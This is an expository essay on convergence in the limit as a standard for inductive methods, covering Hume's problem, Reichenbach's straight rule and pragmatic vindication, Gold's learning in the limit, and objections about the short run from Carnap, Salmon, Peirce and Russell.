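# Convergence in the Limit and the Short-Run Problem

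## The problem of induction and what convergence in the limit means

Convergence in the limit is a standard of success for methods of learning from experience. A method meets it if, as observations continue without end, its answers eventually become correct and stay correct. If the answer is a number, the method's estimates must eventually come within any chosen distance of the correct number and stay within it. Nobody needs to know when this has happened. Philosophers adopted the standard to defend induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and computer scientists apply it to programs that learn. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte 2005) traces the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that science would find the truth in the limit of inquiry, through William James and Hans Reichenbach to Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam. The cognitive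 scientist Mark Gold developed the same idea independently while studying how people acquire language.

It is a very patient standard, and its appeal is hard to see without the difficulty that drove philosophers to it.

### Hume's problem

Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume considers two kinds of argument for this expectation and argues that neither justifies it. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, establishes something whose denial is a contradiction. But a change in the course of nature is not a contradiction, since we can imagine a substance that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Arguments from experience, which Hume calls probable, all suppose, he holds, that the future will resemble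 the past, so anyone who defends that supposition by pointing to experience is "evidently going in a circle". Claiming only that inductive conclusions are likely to be true does not avoid the circle if the evidence is that they have mostly been true so far.

Hume writes that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and he did not conclude that people should stop expecting bread to nourish them. Commentators disagree about how sceptical he meant to be. The philosopher Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument premise by premise and has to add a final premise that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning connects its starting point to its conclusion. Some commentators doubt that Hume ever took this last step, and defenders of convergence reject it. They grant that no argument shows the next inductive conclusion to be true,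 or even probable, and look instead for some merit in the inductive method that mathematics can establish without assuming that nature is uniform.

### Methods, data and frequencies

In this kind of mathematics, an *inductive method* is any rule that gives an output for every finite body of data. The output may be a conjecture, an estimate or "no opinion yet", which Schulte writes as a question mark. The method may be a statistical formula, a scientist's trained judgement or even a silly rule.

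The data come in one at a time and form a *data sequence*, such as "black raven, black raven, white raven" or "heads, tails, heads". The theory assumes that the sequence never ends. This is an idealization, since nobody will toss a coin infinitely often, but without it there would be no limit. Each infinite data sequence counts as one possible world. At any moment the learner has seen only the beginning of the actual sequence, and infinitely many worlds share that beginning.

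The *relative frequency* of an outcome is its share of the observations so far. If *m* of the first *n* tosses of a coin land heads, the relative frequency of heads is *m/n*. The *straight rule*, which Reichenbach made famous, takes this observed share as the estimate for the sequence as a whole. Here is the rule at work on ten tosses:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
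| Result | H | T | H | H | T | H | T | H | H | T |
| Heads so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Estimate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

After one toss, the rule gives the estimate that the coin always lands heads. Henderson grants that the rule can be quite wrong early in a sequence, because it follows every chance fluctuation in the sample.

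The rule estimates the *limiting frequency*, the value that the relative frequency approaches as the tosses go on for ever. Ten tosses do not determine this value. It is 1 if every later toss lands heads, 0 if every later toss lands tails, and other continuations give every value in between. There may also be no limiting frequency. For example, a sequence might open with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before it. The relative frequency of heads is then exactly one third at the end of every run of tails and close to two thirds at the end of every long run of heads, so it never approaches a single value.

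### Getting there and staying there

Reichenbach (1938), in *Probability and Induction*, gives the definition that the word "approaches" stands for. The relative frequency has the limit *p* if, for any margin, however small, there is a point in the sequence from which the relative frequency lies within that margin of *p* and never leaves it again. In symbols, with *f(n)* for the relative frequency after *n* observations:

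> for every ε > 0 there is an *N* such that, for all *n* ≥ *N*, |*f(n)* − *p*| ≤ ε.

A method of estimation converges in the limit if its estimates satisfy the same condition, with the estimate after *n* observations replacing *f(n)*.

In this definition the time is chosen after the margin, so a smaller margin may need a later time. Suppose that the ten tosses in the table repeat for ever, so that the limiting frequency of heads is 0.6. The straight rule's estimate stays within 0.1 of that value from the fifth toss on, within 0.01 from the sixtieth, and within 0.001 from the six-hundredth. It never settles on 0.6, because although every fifth toss brings it to exactly that value, the next toss moves it away again, by less and less as the sequence grows. Convergence allows an estimate to keep changing for ever, provided that, for any margin, it eventually stays within that margin of the limiting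 frequency.

The straight rule converges in every world with a limiting frequency. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, because the rule's estimate is the relative frequency, and the limiting frequency is the number that the relative frequency approaches. The proof assumes nothing about coins or the uniformity of nature. Reichenbach based his justification of induction on this modest result.

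Closeness has no meaning for yes-or-no questions, so the definition is simpler. A method converges if, after some finite time, it always gives the correct answer. Gold used the same standard for learning a language from examples. According to the abstract of his 1967 paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, there must be a finite time after which the learner's guesses "will all be the same and they will be correct". A method that alternated between yes and no would be right infinitely often but would never converge.

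In the stock example, an ornithologist examines ravens one after another to find out whether all of them are black. The generalization covers only the ravens in the sequence, so a white raven that is never observed does not count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two methods. A bold method conjectures that all ravens are black after one black raven is observed, and keeps to this unless a raven of another colour turns up, when it switches permanently to "not all ravens are black". A sceptical method never goes beyond what the observations logically imply, so it answers "not all" once a white raven appears and otherwise gives no answer.

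If there is a white raven somewhere in the sequence, both methods end with the correct answer. If there is none, the bold method is correct from the first bird onwards, while the sceptical method withholds its opinion forever and so never gives the correct answer. The bold method therefore converges to the truth in every world that the question allows, and learning theorists call such a method *reliable*. The sceptical method falls short only because it never generalizes, and so cannot reach a true generalization. This criticism does not assume that black ravens make further black ravens more likely, and the next raven may always be white.

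### No bell tolls

The ornithologist can be certain that the bold method will eventually settle on the truth, but no number of black ravens can make it certain that the method has already done so. After a million black ravens, the conjecture "all are black" may be true, in which case the method settled on the truth long ago, or the next raven may be white. The observations so far are the same in both cases. Schulte borrows a phrase from William James to say that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

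A white raven proves one of the two answers, but no run of tosses can confirm an estimate of a limiting frequency or rule one out. Whatever the first *n* tosses were, the frequency could still converge to any value from 0 to 1. Reichenbach admitted that an observer with *n* observations does not know whether *n* is large enough for the margin in question, and that a larger deviation may still come. He replied that the observer need not stop at *n* but can keep observing and replace the old estimate with the new one, and that if there is a limit, this procedure must at some time lead to it.

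"At some time" is weaker than it sounds because "for every world" comes before "there is a time".

### For every world a time, or one time for every world

The ten tosses could continue in three different ways. In the first world, the same ten results repeat forever, so the limiting frequency of heads is 0.6. In the second, all later tosses land tails, and the limiting frequency is 0. In the third, a million tails follow and then only heads, so the limiting frequency is 1. The straight rule converges to the correct value in all three worlds. Its estimate stays within 0.1 of that value from toss 5 in the first, toss 60 in the second, and toss 10,000,040 in the third. Yet at toss ten the data are the same in all three worlds, and the estimate in each is 0.6.

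A *pointwise* guarantee has the form "for every world there is a time by which the method has succeeded", and that time may differ from world to world. A *uniform* guarantee has the form "there is a time by which the method has succeeded in every world", so one could write down a deadline before the first observation. If only finitely many worlds are possible, a pointwise guarantee implies a uniform one, because the latest of the success times is a deadline for all of them. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no latest time. For example, the straight rule takes even longer if the million tails are replaced by a billion, or by any larger number.

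Ordinary coins no doubt never land tails a million times in a row, but dismissing such a world as too improbable assumes something about how coins behave beyond the data we have. Hume asked what entitles us to make such assumptions.

The straight rule can't guarantee a correct answer to the raven question by any fixed number of observations, and neither can any other method. Suppose a method always answered correctly by raven number *N*. Compare the world in which every raven is black with the world in which the first white raven is number *N* + 1. The first *N* observations are the same in both worlds, and a method's output depends only on the data, so the method gives the same output after *N* ravens in both. Since the correct answers differ, the method is wrong or silent in at least one of the two worlds, whatever *N* is and however the method works.

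Uniform guarantees do exist for more modest questions. Anyone can say whether the first hundred ravens are all black after seeing a hundred ravens. Schulte reports that, in general, a worst-case bound on the time to the truth is feasible only where the data are sure to eventually entail the correct answer, and such questions pose no genuine problem of induction. Even then, there may be no such bound. Suppose the ornithologist somehow knows that a white raven will appear and wants to know only its position in the sequence. The ornithologist will know the answer once the white raven appears, but nobody can say in advance how many ravens that will take at most.

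A learner may be able to recognize that its guess is correct even when no deadline has been set, and Gold's work on languages separates these two conditions. He treated a language as a set of strings of symbols and distinguished learning in the limit from *finite identification*, in which the learner must also recognize that its guess is correct, and from *fixed-time identification*, in which the deadline is set beforehand. The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* describes a learner that always guesses that the language consists of just the strings seen so far. If the language is finite and every string in it eventually appears, the guess will become correct and then stay the same, but the learner cannot tell when this has happened. Gold showed that the class of all finite languages is learnable in the limit, but that no learner can identify every language in the class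 finitely or by a fixed time.

A limit guarantee of the usual, pointwise kind means that in each world it covers, the method's answers eventually become and remain correct, or within any chosen margin of correct. It doesn't specify when this happens or how the method behaves before then, and the standing objection to such guarantees is that they allow anything to happen in the meantime.

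## Reichenbach's argument that induction succeeds if any method does

Reichenbach knew that the straight rule guarantees little, but he thought that guarantee was enough to answer Hume. He makes his case in *Probability and Induction*, the last chapter of *Experience and Prediction*. He accepts Hume's negative results but thinks Hume wrongly assumed that a justification of induction must prove that induction will succeed.

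Reichenbach argues that a proof that induction will succeed would be sufficient to justify it, but is not necessary. Suppose a man is gravely ill, and his physician does not know whether an operation will save him, but does know that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. The man has good reason to have the operation, although nobody has shown that it will work. In general, when we cannot meet conditions that would guarantee success, we should at least meet the conditions necessary for it.

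A real physician learns such things by induction from earlier patients. Reichenbach admits this and uses the case only for its logical form. He needs a statement of the same form about induction itself, one he can prove without using induction.

### Redefining the aim

People usually describe the aim of induction as foreseeing the future, which Reichenbach finds too vague for a proof. He replaces it with a mathematical aim, "to find series of events whose frequency of occurrence converges toward a limit".

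Reichenbach regards this as a wider aim than Hume's. Hume asked about regularities without exceptions, such as bread that always nourishes, which are the special case in which the limiting frequency is 1. Statistical laws, such as the death rate from a disease, have limiting frequencies between 0 and 1. He also defines probability as limiting frequency, so on his view anyone who finds the limits has all the probabilities needed for prediction.

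Nobody knows whether this aim is attainable. Reichenbach calls a world "predictable" if it is orderly enough for us to construct series with a limit, and he admits that ours may not be. But if a series does have a limiting frequency, the straight rule's estimates will converge to it, which is not true of every method. For example, someone who always adds 0.1 to the observed frequency will approach 0.7 when the limiting frequency is 0.6.

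### The four cases

Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, a later restatement, also covers series without a limit. Induction will not find a limit there, but neither will any other method. This gives four cases:

| | The series has a limiting frequency | It has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight rule** | Finds it eventually | Fails |
| **Another method** | Finds it or misses it, depending on the method | Fails |

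The top left cell follows from the definition of a limit, although "eventually" could mean toss 5 or toss 10,000,040. The bottom left cell includes the person who adds 0.1 and always misses, but also methods that find the limit, perhaps sooner than the straight rule does. Both cells on the right are true by definition, since no method can find a limit that does not exist. The straight rule therefore succeeds whenever any other method does, and in some cases where others fail. Briesen, who recently tried to rehabilitate the argument in *In Defence of Science*, calls this a claim of optimality, meaning that induction is sure to be no worse than any alternative and may be better.

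Getting from the table to the advice to use induction requires a further principle. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, finds Reichenbach unclear on this point and offers two principles from decision theory. Under the maximin rule, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the dominance principle, we prefer an option that does at least as well as its rival in every case and better in some. If success and failure are the only outcomes, maximin gives a tie, because every method's worst outcome is failure. Dominance favours the straight rule over any method that can miss an existing limit, but not over another method that is also certain to find one.

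A popular simplification of the argument replaces limits with uniformity, so that either nature is uniform and induction works, or nature is not uniform and no method works. Shaffer (2019) reports in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* that the philosopher Wesley Salmon called this a false dichotomy, because nature could be uniform to any degree. Reichenbach's own version avoids the objection, since a series either has a limiting frequency or does not. But a series can have a limiting frequency and still behave erratically for its first billion members, and most people would not call such a series uniform.

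### Blind posits

The guarantee covers the whole procedure of making and revising estimates, but someone who has to act after ten tosses has only one estimate. Reichenbach replies that the estimate is a *posit*, a statement we treat as true without knowing that it is, as a gambler does when placing a bet.

Someone who bets that a die will show a number other than 1 knows that the chance of winning is 5/6. Reichenbach calls this an *appraised* posit. Someone who posits a limiting frequency of 0.6 after ten tosses does not know the chance of being right, so this posit is *blind*. Reichenbach says it is the best posit available but may still be rather bad.

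A blind posit has the advantage that later observations can correct it. Reichenbach calls this procedure of positing and correcting the *method of anticipation*, because at each step we act as though the observed frequency had already settled near its limit.

Further inductions can turn a blind posit into an appraised one. Pincock's *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* illustrates this with one of Reichenbach's examples. Copper and iron melt when they get hot enough, but carbon has not melted at any temperature tried. Someone who considered only the carbon samples would conclude by induction that carbon never melts. But nearly all other substances melt at some temperature, and an induction across substances supports the conclusion that carbon will too. Scientists prefer this wider induction and correct the narrower one. However, the wider induction rests on its own blind posit, and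 appraising that posit would require another. Reichenbach concluded that the system of knowledge as a whole is a blind posit.

### The clairvoyant

Some methods might find a limiting frequency sooner than the straight rule does. In *Probability and Induction* Reichenbach imagines a clairvoyant who can name the limit while the observed frequency is still far from it. He would welcome such a person, but the clairvoyant may be an impostor. To find out, we would compare the forecasts with later observations and, if they agreed, infer by induction that they would continue to agree.

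If the clairvoyant passes the test, we have an inductive reason to follow the clairvoyant instead of the straight rule. Reichenbach sees no contradiction here, and thinks science often uses induction to find methods better than simple induction. The straight rule keeps its special position because we can prove that it will find any limit there is, and we have no such proof for the clairvoyant.

We can, however, prove the same thing about other rules. Reichenbach points out that one may add a correction to the observed frequency and still be certain of finding the limit, provided that the correction shrinks to zero. He therefore gives up his claim that induction is necessary for finding a limit, as the operation was for the patient's recovery, and says instead that it is *sufficient* for finding a limit if there is one. He prefers the straight rule because he thinks it has the smallest risk,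 but he does not think the choice matters much.

The revision weakens the comparison with the physician, who said the operation was the only possible remedy. If the patient learns instead that many treatments would each work if any treatment does, he has a reason to choose one of them, but no reason yet to choose the operation over the others.

Reichenbach continues to call the "applicability" of induction a necessary condition of there being a limit. This is correct, but it only restates the sufficiency claim. If induction finds every limit, then no limit can exist that induction would miss. It does not follow that anyone has to use induction to find a limit.

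### Validating and vindicating

The philosopher Herbert Feigl distinguished two ways of justifying something. To *validate* a claim is to derive it from principles one already accepts, as a geometer derives a theorem from axioms. The most basic principles cannot be derived from others, but one may still be able to *vindicate* them by showing that adopting them serves an aim. Reichenbach's argument is a vindication of induction.

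In *On the vindication of induction* (1961), Feigl treats adopting a rule for making predictions as an action whose aim is to predict as successfully as possible. He concedes that this case is odd, because we normally justify an action by what experience has taught us about its effects. That kind of justification relies on induction, so it cannot be used to justify induction as a whole. Many of his contemporaries thought it was confused to ask whether induction is reasonable, because, they argued, using induction is part of what "reasonable" means. Feigl replies that the word is ambiguous. We can agree that people who use induction count as reasonable and still ask whether induction is a good means to their ends.

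A vindication gives us no reason to believe any particular inductive conclusion. The epistemologist Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, objects that Reichenbach's argument is therefore compatible with the deepest scepticism. Bertrand Russell made a similar complaint in 1944. According to Pincock, Russell saw no gain in describing knowledge as a tool for prediction, because if the future does not turn out as predicted, the tool is "no better than astrology".

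Reichenbach can answer the comparison with astrology, since nobody can prove that astrology would find a limit if there were one. He can't answer BonJour in the same way, because he never claimed to show that inductive conclusions are probably true. Whether this is a failure depends on whether one still wants such an argument, which Hume showed to be unavailable. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledges that Reichenbach's arguments have not persuaded most philosophers, although he considers the problem genuine and important.

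### Prediction without a limit

Both "fails" entries on the right of the table depend on Reichenbach's definition of the aim. If each run of heads or tails is twice as long as the one before, the sequence has no limiting frequency, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every toss. Someone who always bets on the outcome that has been more common so far will be wrong for roughly the first third of every long run. If the aim is to predict the next toss, another method can succeed where the straight rule does badly, and the dominance argument no longer holds.

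Reichenbach knew of this objection and made two replies. The first is that a series doesn't need a limit if it breaks up into subseries that have limits, as the doubling sequence does. The share of heads among tosses directly after a head approaches 1, because even a very long run of heads ends only once. The share of heads among tosses directly after a tail approaches 0. Someone who applies the straight rule to these two subseries will soon bet that each toss will match the one before, and will then lose only the first toss of each run.

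The second reply concerns a world in which no series of ordinary events has a limit, but a clairvoyant predicts each event. Reichenbach points out that the clairvoyant's hits and misses also form a series. If the clairvoyant is always right, the frequency of hits has the limit 1, and for a less reliable one it is lower. So any world in which prediction succeeds contains at least one series with a limit.

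The last step needs more argument, because a useful forecaster's success rate may have no limit. In the doubling sequence, the success rate of the person who bets on the more common outcome keeps swinging between about one half and two thirds. Reichenbach could again look for subseries with limits, but he has not proved that he would always find them.

A larger difficulty is that both replies show only that induction would work on some series. To benefit, a person tossing the coin must think of sorting the tosses by what came before, or have a clairvoyant whose record can be checked. The straight rule doesn't specify which series to count. Gerhard Schurz later based a repair of the argument on checking the records of other predictors.

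### Limits that come too late

One can also object that Reichenbach's aim is too modest, since a series may converge too late for any human to notice. Russell complained in 1948, as Pincock reports, that statements about limiting frequencies are "hypothetical and forever unascertainable", and preferred to define probability by frequencies in finite classes.

Reichenbach treats infinite series as convenient idealizations, like the points without width in geometry. He says that applications depend on a *practical limit*, which exists when the frequency settles down within a stretch that human beings can observe, whatever it does afterwards. Convergence that comes too late to be observed then counts as no convergence. He does not think that this damages his argument, which never assumed that induction would succeed.

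The new aim is closer to what people want from predictions. But it moves every world in which convergence comes too late from the left column of the table to the right, and we cannot tell from the argument how many worlds remain on the left.

### Nothing to lose

Even if induction is our only hope, it does not follow that we should try it. Reichenbach compares us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea, where nobody can tell him whether there are any fish. He advises the man to cast his net anyway, because he is certain to catch nothing if he doesn't.

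This is good advice if the fisherman risks little by casting his net. The table shows only whether a method finds the limit, not what might be lost by trying it. The fisherman might lose his net, or a day he could have spent in waters he knows. The operation might kill a patient who would otherwise have lived for another year. Reichenbach also mentions Magellan, who had to sail along the coast of the Americas to find a passage, without knowing that there was one. Magellan found it, but he was killed before the voyage ended.

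Whether such risks are worth taking depends on the stakes and the odds, and a blind posit comes without odds.

The paper *Going For Broke* (2010) holds that arguments from desperation can be very strong under the right conditions, but that Reichenbach's argument meets only some of those conditions.

In Reichenbach's favour, little is at stake when the task is only to estimate a frequency. An estimate doesn't affect how a coin lands, and the next toss gives a chance to correct a mistake. Refusing to use induction also has drawbacks. As Reichenbach points out, a driver who has given it up has no reason to turn the wheel right rather than left in order to go right. But drivers act on their predictions, and one bad turn may kill them. The premise that there is nothing to lose therefore holds only for agents whose early mistakes can't put success out of reach.

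### Russell's artificial classes

Russell thought he could show that Reichenbach's principle was false. In his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, which Pincock discusses, he supposes that every observed member of one class, such as ravens, has also belonged to a second class, such as black things. If we remove the next raven from the class of black things, every raven observed so far still belongs to this trimmed class. The same kind of induction then leads us to expect that the next raven will belong to it too, but we have excluded that raven. Because we can build endlessly many such classes, Russell concluded that induction is valid only for classes with suitable properties, and that our knowledge of which classes are suitable cannot come entirely from experience.

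Reichenbach replied in a long letter in 1949. He argued that a posit is a decision, so it cannot be false, and we can have reasons for making it that do not depend on believing it. He added that the straight rule works even for artificial classes. One such class contains everything except the members of a series that come after the hundredth. The first hundred members all belong to it, so the rule's estimate after a hundred observations is 1. No later member belongs to it, so the estimate falls to 0.5 after two hundred observations, 0.1 after a thousand and 0.01 after ten thousand, approaching the correct limit of 0.

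Pincock agrees that Russell had not shown the posit to be false, but he thinks Reichenbach missed the force of the example. Suppose nobody has heated anything above 2000 degrees Celsius. One scientist concludes from the evidence that every substance melts at some temperature, so carbon must melt above 2000 degrees. Another invents a word and says that a substance "smelts" if it melts below 2000 degrees or never melts. From the same evidence, this scientist concludes that every substance smelts, so carbon will never melt. Both have used induction, but they make opposite predictions about carbon in a hotter furnace. Until somebody builds one, Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

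In his letter, Reichenbach wrote that continued observation would "soon" bring the estimate for an artificial class down, but how soon depends on how much evidence came before. If the first hundred members observed belong to the class, it takes a hundred outside it to bring the estimate down to one half, and if the first billion belong, it takes a billion.

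## Why a limit guarantee permits any conduct in the short run

Reichenbach supplied the material for the standing objection himself. When he admitted that the straight rule is not the only rule certain to find a limiting frequency, he described a whole family of others. If *f(n)* is the observed frequency after *n* observations, each rule that *Probability and Induction* puts in this family gives the estimate

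> *f(n)* + *c(n)*,

where *c(n)* is a correction that approaches zero as *n* grows. The correction may depend on the number of observations, on the observed frequency or on both. The straight rule is the member of the family whose correction is always zero.

If there is a limiting frequency, all these rules converge to it. The estimate's distance from the limiting frequency is at most the observed frequency's distance from it plus the size of the correction, and both of these shrink to zero.

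Some corrections are mild. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* treats the data as if they contained one extra success and one extra failure. After *m* successes in *n* observations, it gives the estimate (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so its correction is (1 − 2*f(n)*)/(*n* + 2). After a single toss that lands heads, Laplace's estimate is 0.67 and the straight rule's is 1. If 90 of the first 100 balls drawn with replacement from an urn are red, the estimates are 0.89 and 0.90.

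Other corrections are unreasonable. Suppose the correction is 1 − 2*f(n)* for the first million draws, which is Laplace's correction without the divisor, and zero after that. For the first million draws the estimate is then 1 − *f(n)*, which falls as the proportion of red balls rises, so 90 red balls in 100 draws give an estimate of 0.10. If the draws continue as they began, the estimate is still 0.10 at draw 1,000,000 and jumps to 0.90 at the next one. At one draw a minute, day and night, it would take almost two years to get a sensible estimate.

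This rule still converges to the limiting frequency whenever one exists, because its correction is zero from some point on and so approaches zero. Reichenbach's argument establishes no more than this for the straight rule.

### Replacing the beginning

The same trick works on any convergent method, including methods for yes-or-no questions. For any number *N*, we can change the method's outputs on all data sets of *N* or fewer observations in any way we like, and the method will still converge as long as we leave all later outputs as they were.

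In any world where the original method succeeds, and for any margin ε, there is a time *T* from which its estimates stay within ε of the correct value. The altered method gives the same estimates from observation *N* + 1 onward, so its estimates also stay within ε from *T* or observation *N* + 1, whichever comes later. The same argument applies to yes-or-no questions, with "correct" in place of "within ε". The altered method therefore succeeds in every world where the original does.

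The new outputs can be unrelated to the data. They could come from a horoscope or alternate between 0 and 1. *N* also has no upper bound. At one observation a second, a trillion observations take more than 31,000 years, and a method can give nonsense for all of them and still converge, as long as the nonsense eventually stops. For example, a rule that adds 0.1 to the observed frequency for the first trillion draws still converges to the correct value, while a rule that adds it forever does not. Nobody could tell the two rules apart until the trillion draws were over.

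The altered method will often succeed later than the original, but it has exactly the same guarantee, because the limit guarantee never included a deadline. A strange beginning can even help. Suppose that 90 of the first 100 balls are red and that exactly one in ten is red from then on. Someone who ignores the data and answers 0.10 for the first million draws has the correct limiting frequency from the start. The straight rule's estimate doesn't come within 0.01 of it until about draw 8,000.

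A convergent method may also make no predictions for the first *N* observations. This is a problem for a defence of induction that Briesen offers. He concedes that if we want to avoid false beliefs as well as gain true ones, suspending judgment would be better than induction in a world without limiting frequencies. He answers that we must make predictions to survive, so we often cannot suspend judgment. That seems right, but we need those predictions soon, and a convergent method may not make any within anyone's lifetime.

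### What a record of estimates can show

Suppose an auditor reviews every estimate a forecaster has made over 10,000 draws and finds them all absurd. The auditor still can't conclude that the forecaster's method fails to converge. If we take the straight rule and replace its outputs on those 10,000 bodies of data with the forecaster's estimates, we get a convergent method that fits the record perfectly, and the forecaster may be using it. Similarly, an excellent record doesn't show that the method converges, because the forecaster might follow the straight rule for 10,000 draws and answer 0.5 from then on.

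An auditor who can read the rule itself can learn more than one who has only a record of its outputs. The auditor can tell from the formula *f(n)* + 0.1, without any draws, that the estimates will end up 0.1 too high. A record can't establish this because convergence depends on the whole rule, and any record contains only finitely many of its outputs.

Records can refute stronger claims. Suppose the forecaster also promises that the correction will never be larger than 1/*n*. After 90 red balls in 100 draws, the estimate must lie between 0.89 and 0.91, so an estimate of 0.10 would violate the bound. Laplace's rule always satisfies this bound. A requirement that constrains the short run is therefore easy to state, but it is harder to say why anyone who wants the truth should accept this one, because it keeps the estimate close to the observed frequency, which may be far from the limiting frequency.

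Philosophers have used the phrase "the short run" for three difficulties that are easy to confuse:

- **Selection:** convergence does not tell us which convergent rule to use.
- **No deadline:** even after we have settled on a rule, we never know how close its estimate is to the limiting frequency.
- **Application:** even if we knew the limiting frequency, we would need a reason to let it guide a single decision or a short series of them.

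### No deadline

Suppose that 900 of the first 1,000 tosses of a coin land heads. The straight rule's estimate is 0.9, but the limiting frequency may still be 0.1. Say that from now on exactly one toss in ten lands heads. At that rate the first thousand tosses would have contained 100 heads, so there is a surplus of 800. Later tosses don't cancel the surplus but only spread it over a longer sequence. After *n* tosses the observed frequency is therefore about 0.1 + 800/*n*, and it falls slowly:

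| Further tosses | Tosses in all | Observed frequency of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 7,000 | 8,000 | 0.20 |
| 79,000 | 80,000 | 0.11 |
| 799,000 | 800,000 | 0.101 |

And this is a lucky case, because the later tosses run at the limiting rate straight away.

Briesen doesn't think the missing deadline is a devastating objection. The guarantee still stands, and he takes our ignorance of whether the rule has already reached the limit as a sign that science is open-ended. This reply is reasonable for an inquiry that can go on indefinitely, but it doesn't help an insurance company that has seen 1,000 cases and has to set its premiums today.

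If the tosses were independent and the chance of heads never changed, one could calculate how unlikely such a misleading start is. But the existence of a limiting frequency implies neither assumption.

Reichenbach's practical limit, which must be reached within a stretch that humans can observe, excludes methods that become accurate too late for us, provided that someone specifies the length of the stretch. If it is two million draws, the rule that inverts the observed frequency for the first million still passes, because it agrees with the straight rule throughout the second million. The practical limit therefore narrows the choice of rules but doesn't settle it. Salmon (1957), in *The Predictive Inference*, reports a similar result from Putnam's doctoral dissertation, which showed that a finite version of the concept of probability removes "a good deal" of the arbitrariness.

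### A single draw

Suppose we know that the limiting frequency of heads is 0.9. This implies nothing about the next ten tosses, which could all land tails without affecting the limit, because changing finitely many results in an infinite sequence never changes its limiting frequency. The proof is the same as the one for altered methods, with toss results in place of the methods' outputs.

Peirce saw the difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Salmon's *The Short Run* (1955) begins with his example. A man must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack contains twenty-five red cards and one black card, and the other contains twenty-five black cards and one red card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. Peirce thought it would be "folly to deny" that the man should choose the pack with more red cards. But he also held that probability belongs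 to kinds of inference that we repeat indefinitely, and that it has no meaning for a single case. Since the man will draw only once, this view leaves unclear why it should matter to him that most draws from that pack are red.

The usual reason for betting on the more frequent outcome is that we will be right more often. This is a good reason for someone who makes many bets. Peirce designed his example so that this reason would not apply, since the man in it bets only once.

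*Probability and Induction* gives a less fanciful case, in which a physician says that a patient with tuberculosis will very probably die, meaning that most patients like him do. If the patient is our friend, we may object that he could be one of the few who recover, and ask why we should base our expectations for him on statistics about other people. Reichenbach admits that this objection sounds convincing. He answers that the prediction of our friend's death is an appraised posit, a bet whose odds we know. This explains what we are doing when we expect him to die, but it doesn't solve Peirce's puzzle of why the odds in a long series should decide how we make a single bet.

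Salmon thought that the whole significance of the theory of probability depended on solving this problem, and was surprised that it had received so little attention. Two years later, in *The Predictive Inference*, Salmon explained how it relates to the problem of induction. Suppose we have observed one sample and want to predict the share of some outcome in another. We can first estimate the long-run frequency from our sample, and then predict that the share in the other sample will be close to it. The first step needs a rule for finding long-run frequencies, and the second needs a rule for applying them. Salmon pointed out that his 1955 paper had tried to justify only a rule of application, assuming that we already know the long-run frequencies.

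Even a perfect vindication of the straight rule would therefore not help Peirce's man. But not every inquirer shares his problem. An ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black, and has no plans that depend on the next raven, has no deadline and does not need to act on the answer.

### Choosing among convergent rules

Rudolf Carnap raised the problem of choosing among convergent rules at the end of *On Inductive Logic* (1945), which outlined his own theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He credited Reichenbach with recognizing that we must justify an inductive rule by its success in some sense, not by how natural it seems. He also agreed that any rule that does not converge is inferior to the straight rule. But he called Reichenbach's argument "only a first step" because infinitely many other rules also converge, including Laplace's rule (with a restriction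 needed to avoid contradictions) and the corresponding rule in Carnap's own theory. As far as convergence goes, he wrote, his theory is "justified to the same extent" as Reichenbach's rule. Yet these rules give different numbers for the same finite data, so he asked for "a more general and stronger method" of comparing them.

Carnap's examples are all respectable rules that soon come close to agreeing, so the choice among them might not seem to matter much. The argument about replacing the beginning makes his criticism much more damaging, because it adds rules that start with horoscopes or upside-down frequencies. Later authors state the objection in this stronger form. Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* reports a long-standing criticism of Reichenbach, that convergence is consistent with "any counterintuitive behaviour in the short run". Kelly and Genin, in *Simplicity and Scientific Questions*,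 quote Carnap's passage and conclude that mere convergence is "too weak to mandate any behavior in the short run". However, they think that requiring a good method's conclusions to be likely to be true is too strong, and they look for a standard in between.

Reichenbach considers the straight rule the least risky because an arbitrary correction may delay convergence. But he also says that a correction may speed up convergence, and that we know nothing about which it will do. This does not seem to make a correction of zero the safest choice. Briesen, who considers selection a serious problem, adds that the other rules work only because they gradually approach the straight rule. By the same reasoning, the straight rule works only because it approaches Laplace's rule. The difference between the two estimates shrinks to zero, so each rule is the other plus a vanishing correction. Briesen also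 argues that the straight rule is simpler, and that argument can't be reversed in this way.

We also cannot exclude a rule merely because its estimate is far from the observed frequency. Reichenbach himself describes a case in which such an estimate is the best one. In nineteen of twenty urns, a quarter of the balls are white, and in the other urn, three quarters are. Someone picks an urn at random, draws four times with replacement, and gets three white balls. The straight rule's estimate is 3/4. But Reichenbach calculates that the probability of having picked the unusual urn is only 9/28, or about 0.32, so he posits 1/4. This correction of −1/2 after only four draws is sensible because we know what is in the urns. Reichenbach admits that we are not generally entitled to assume such knowledge.

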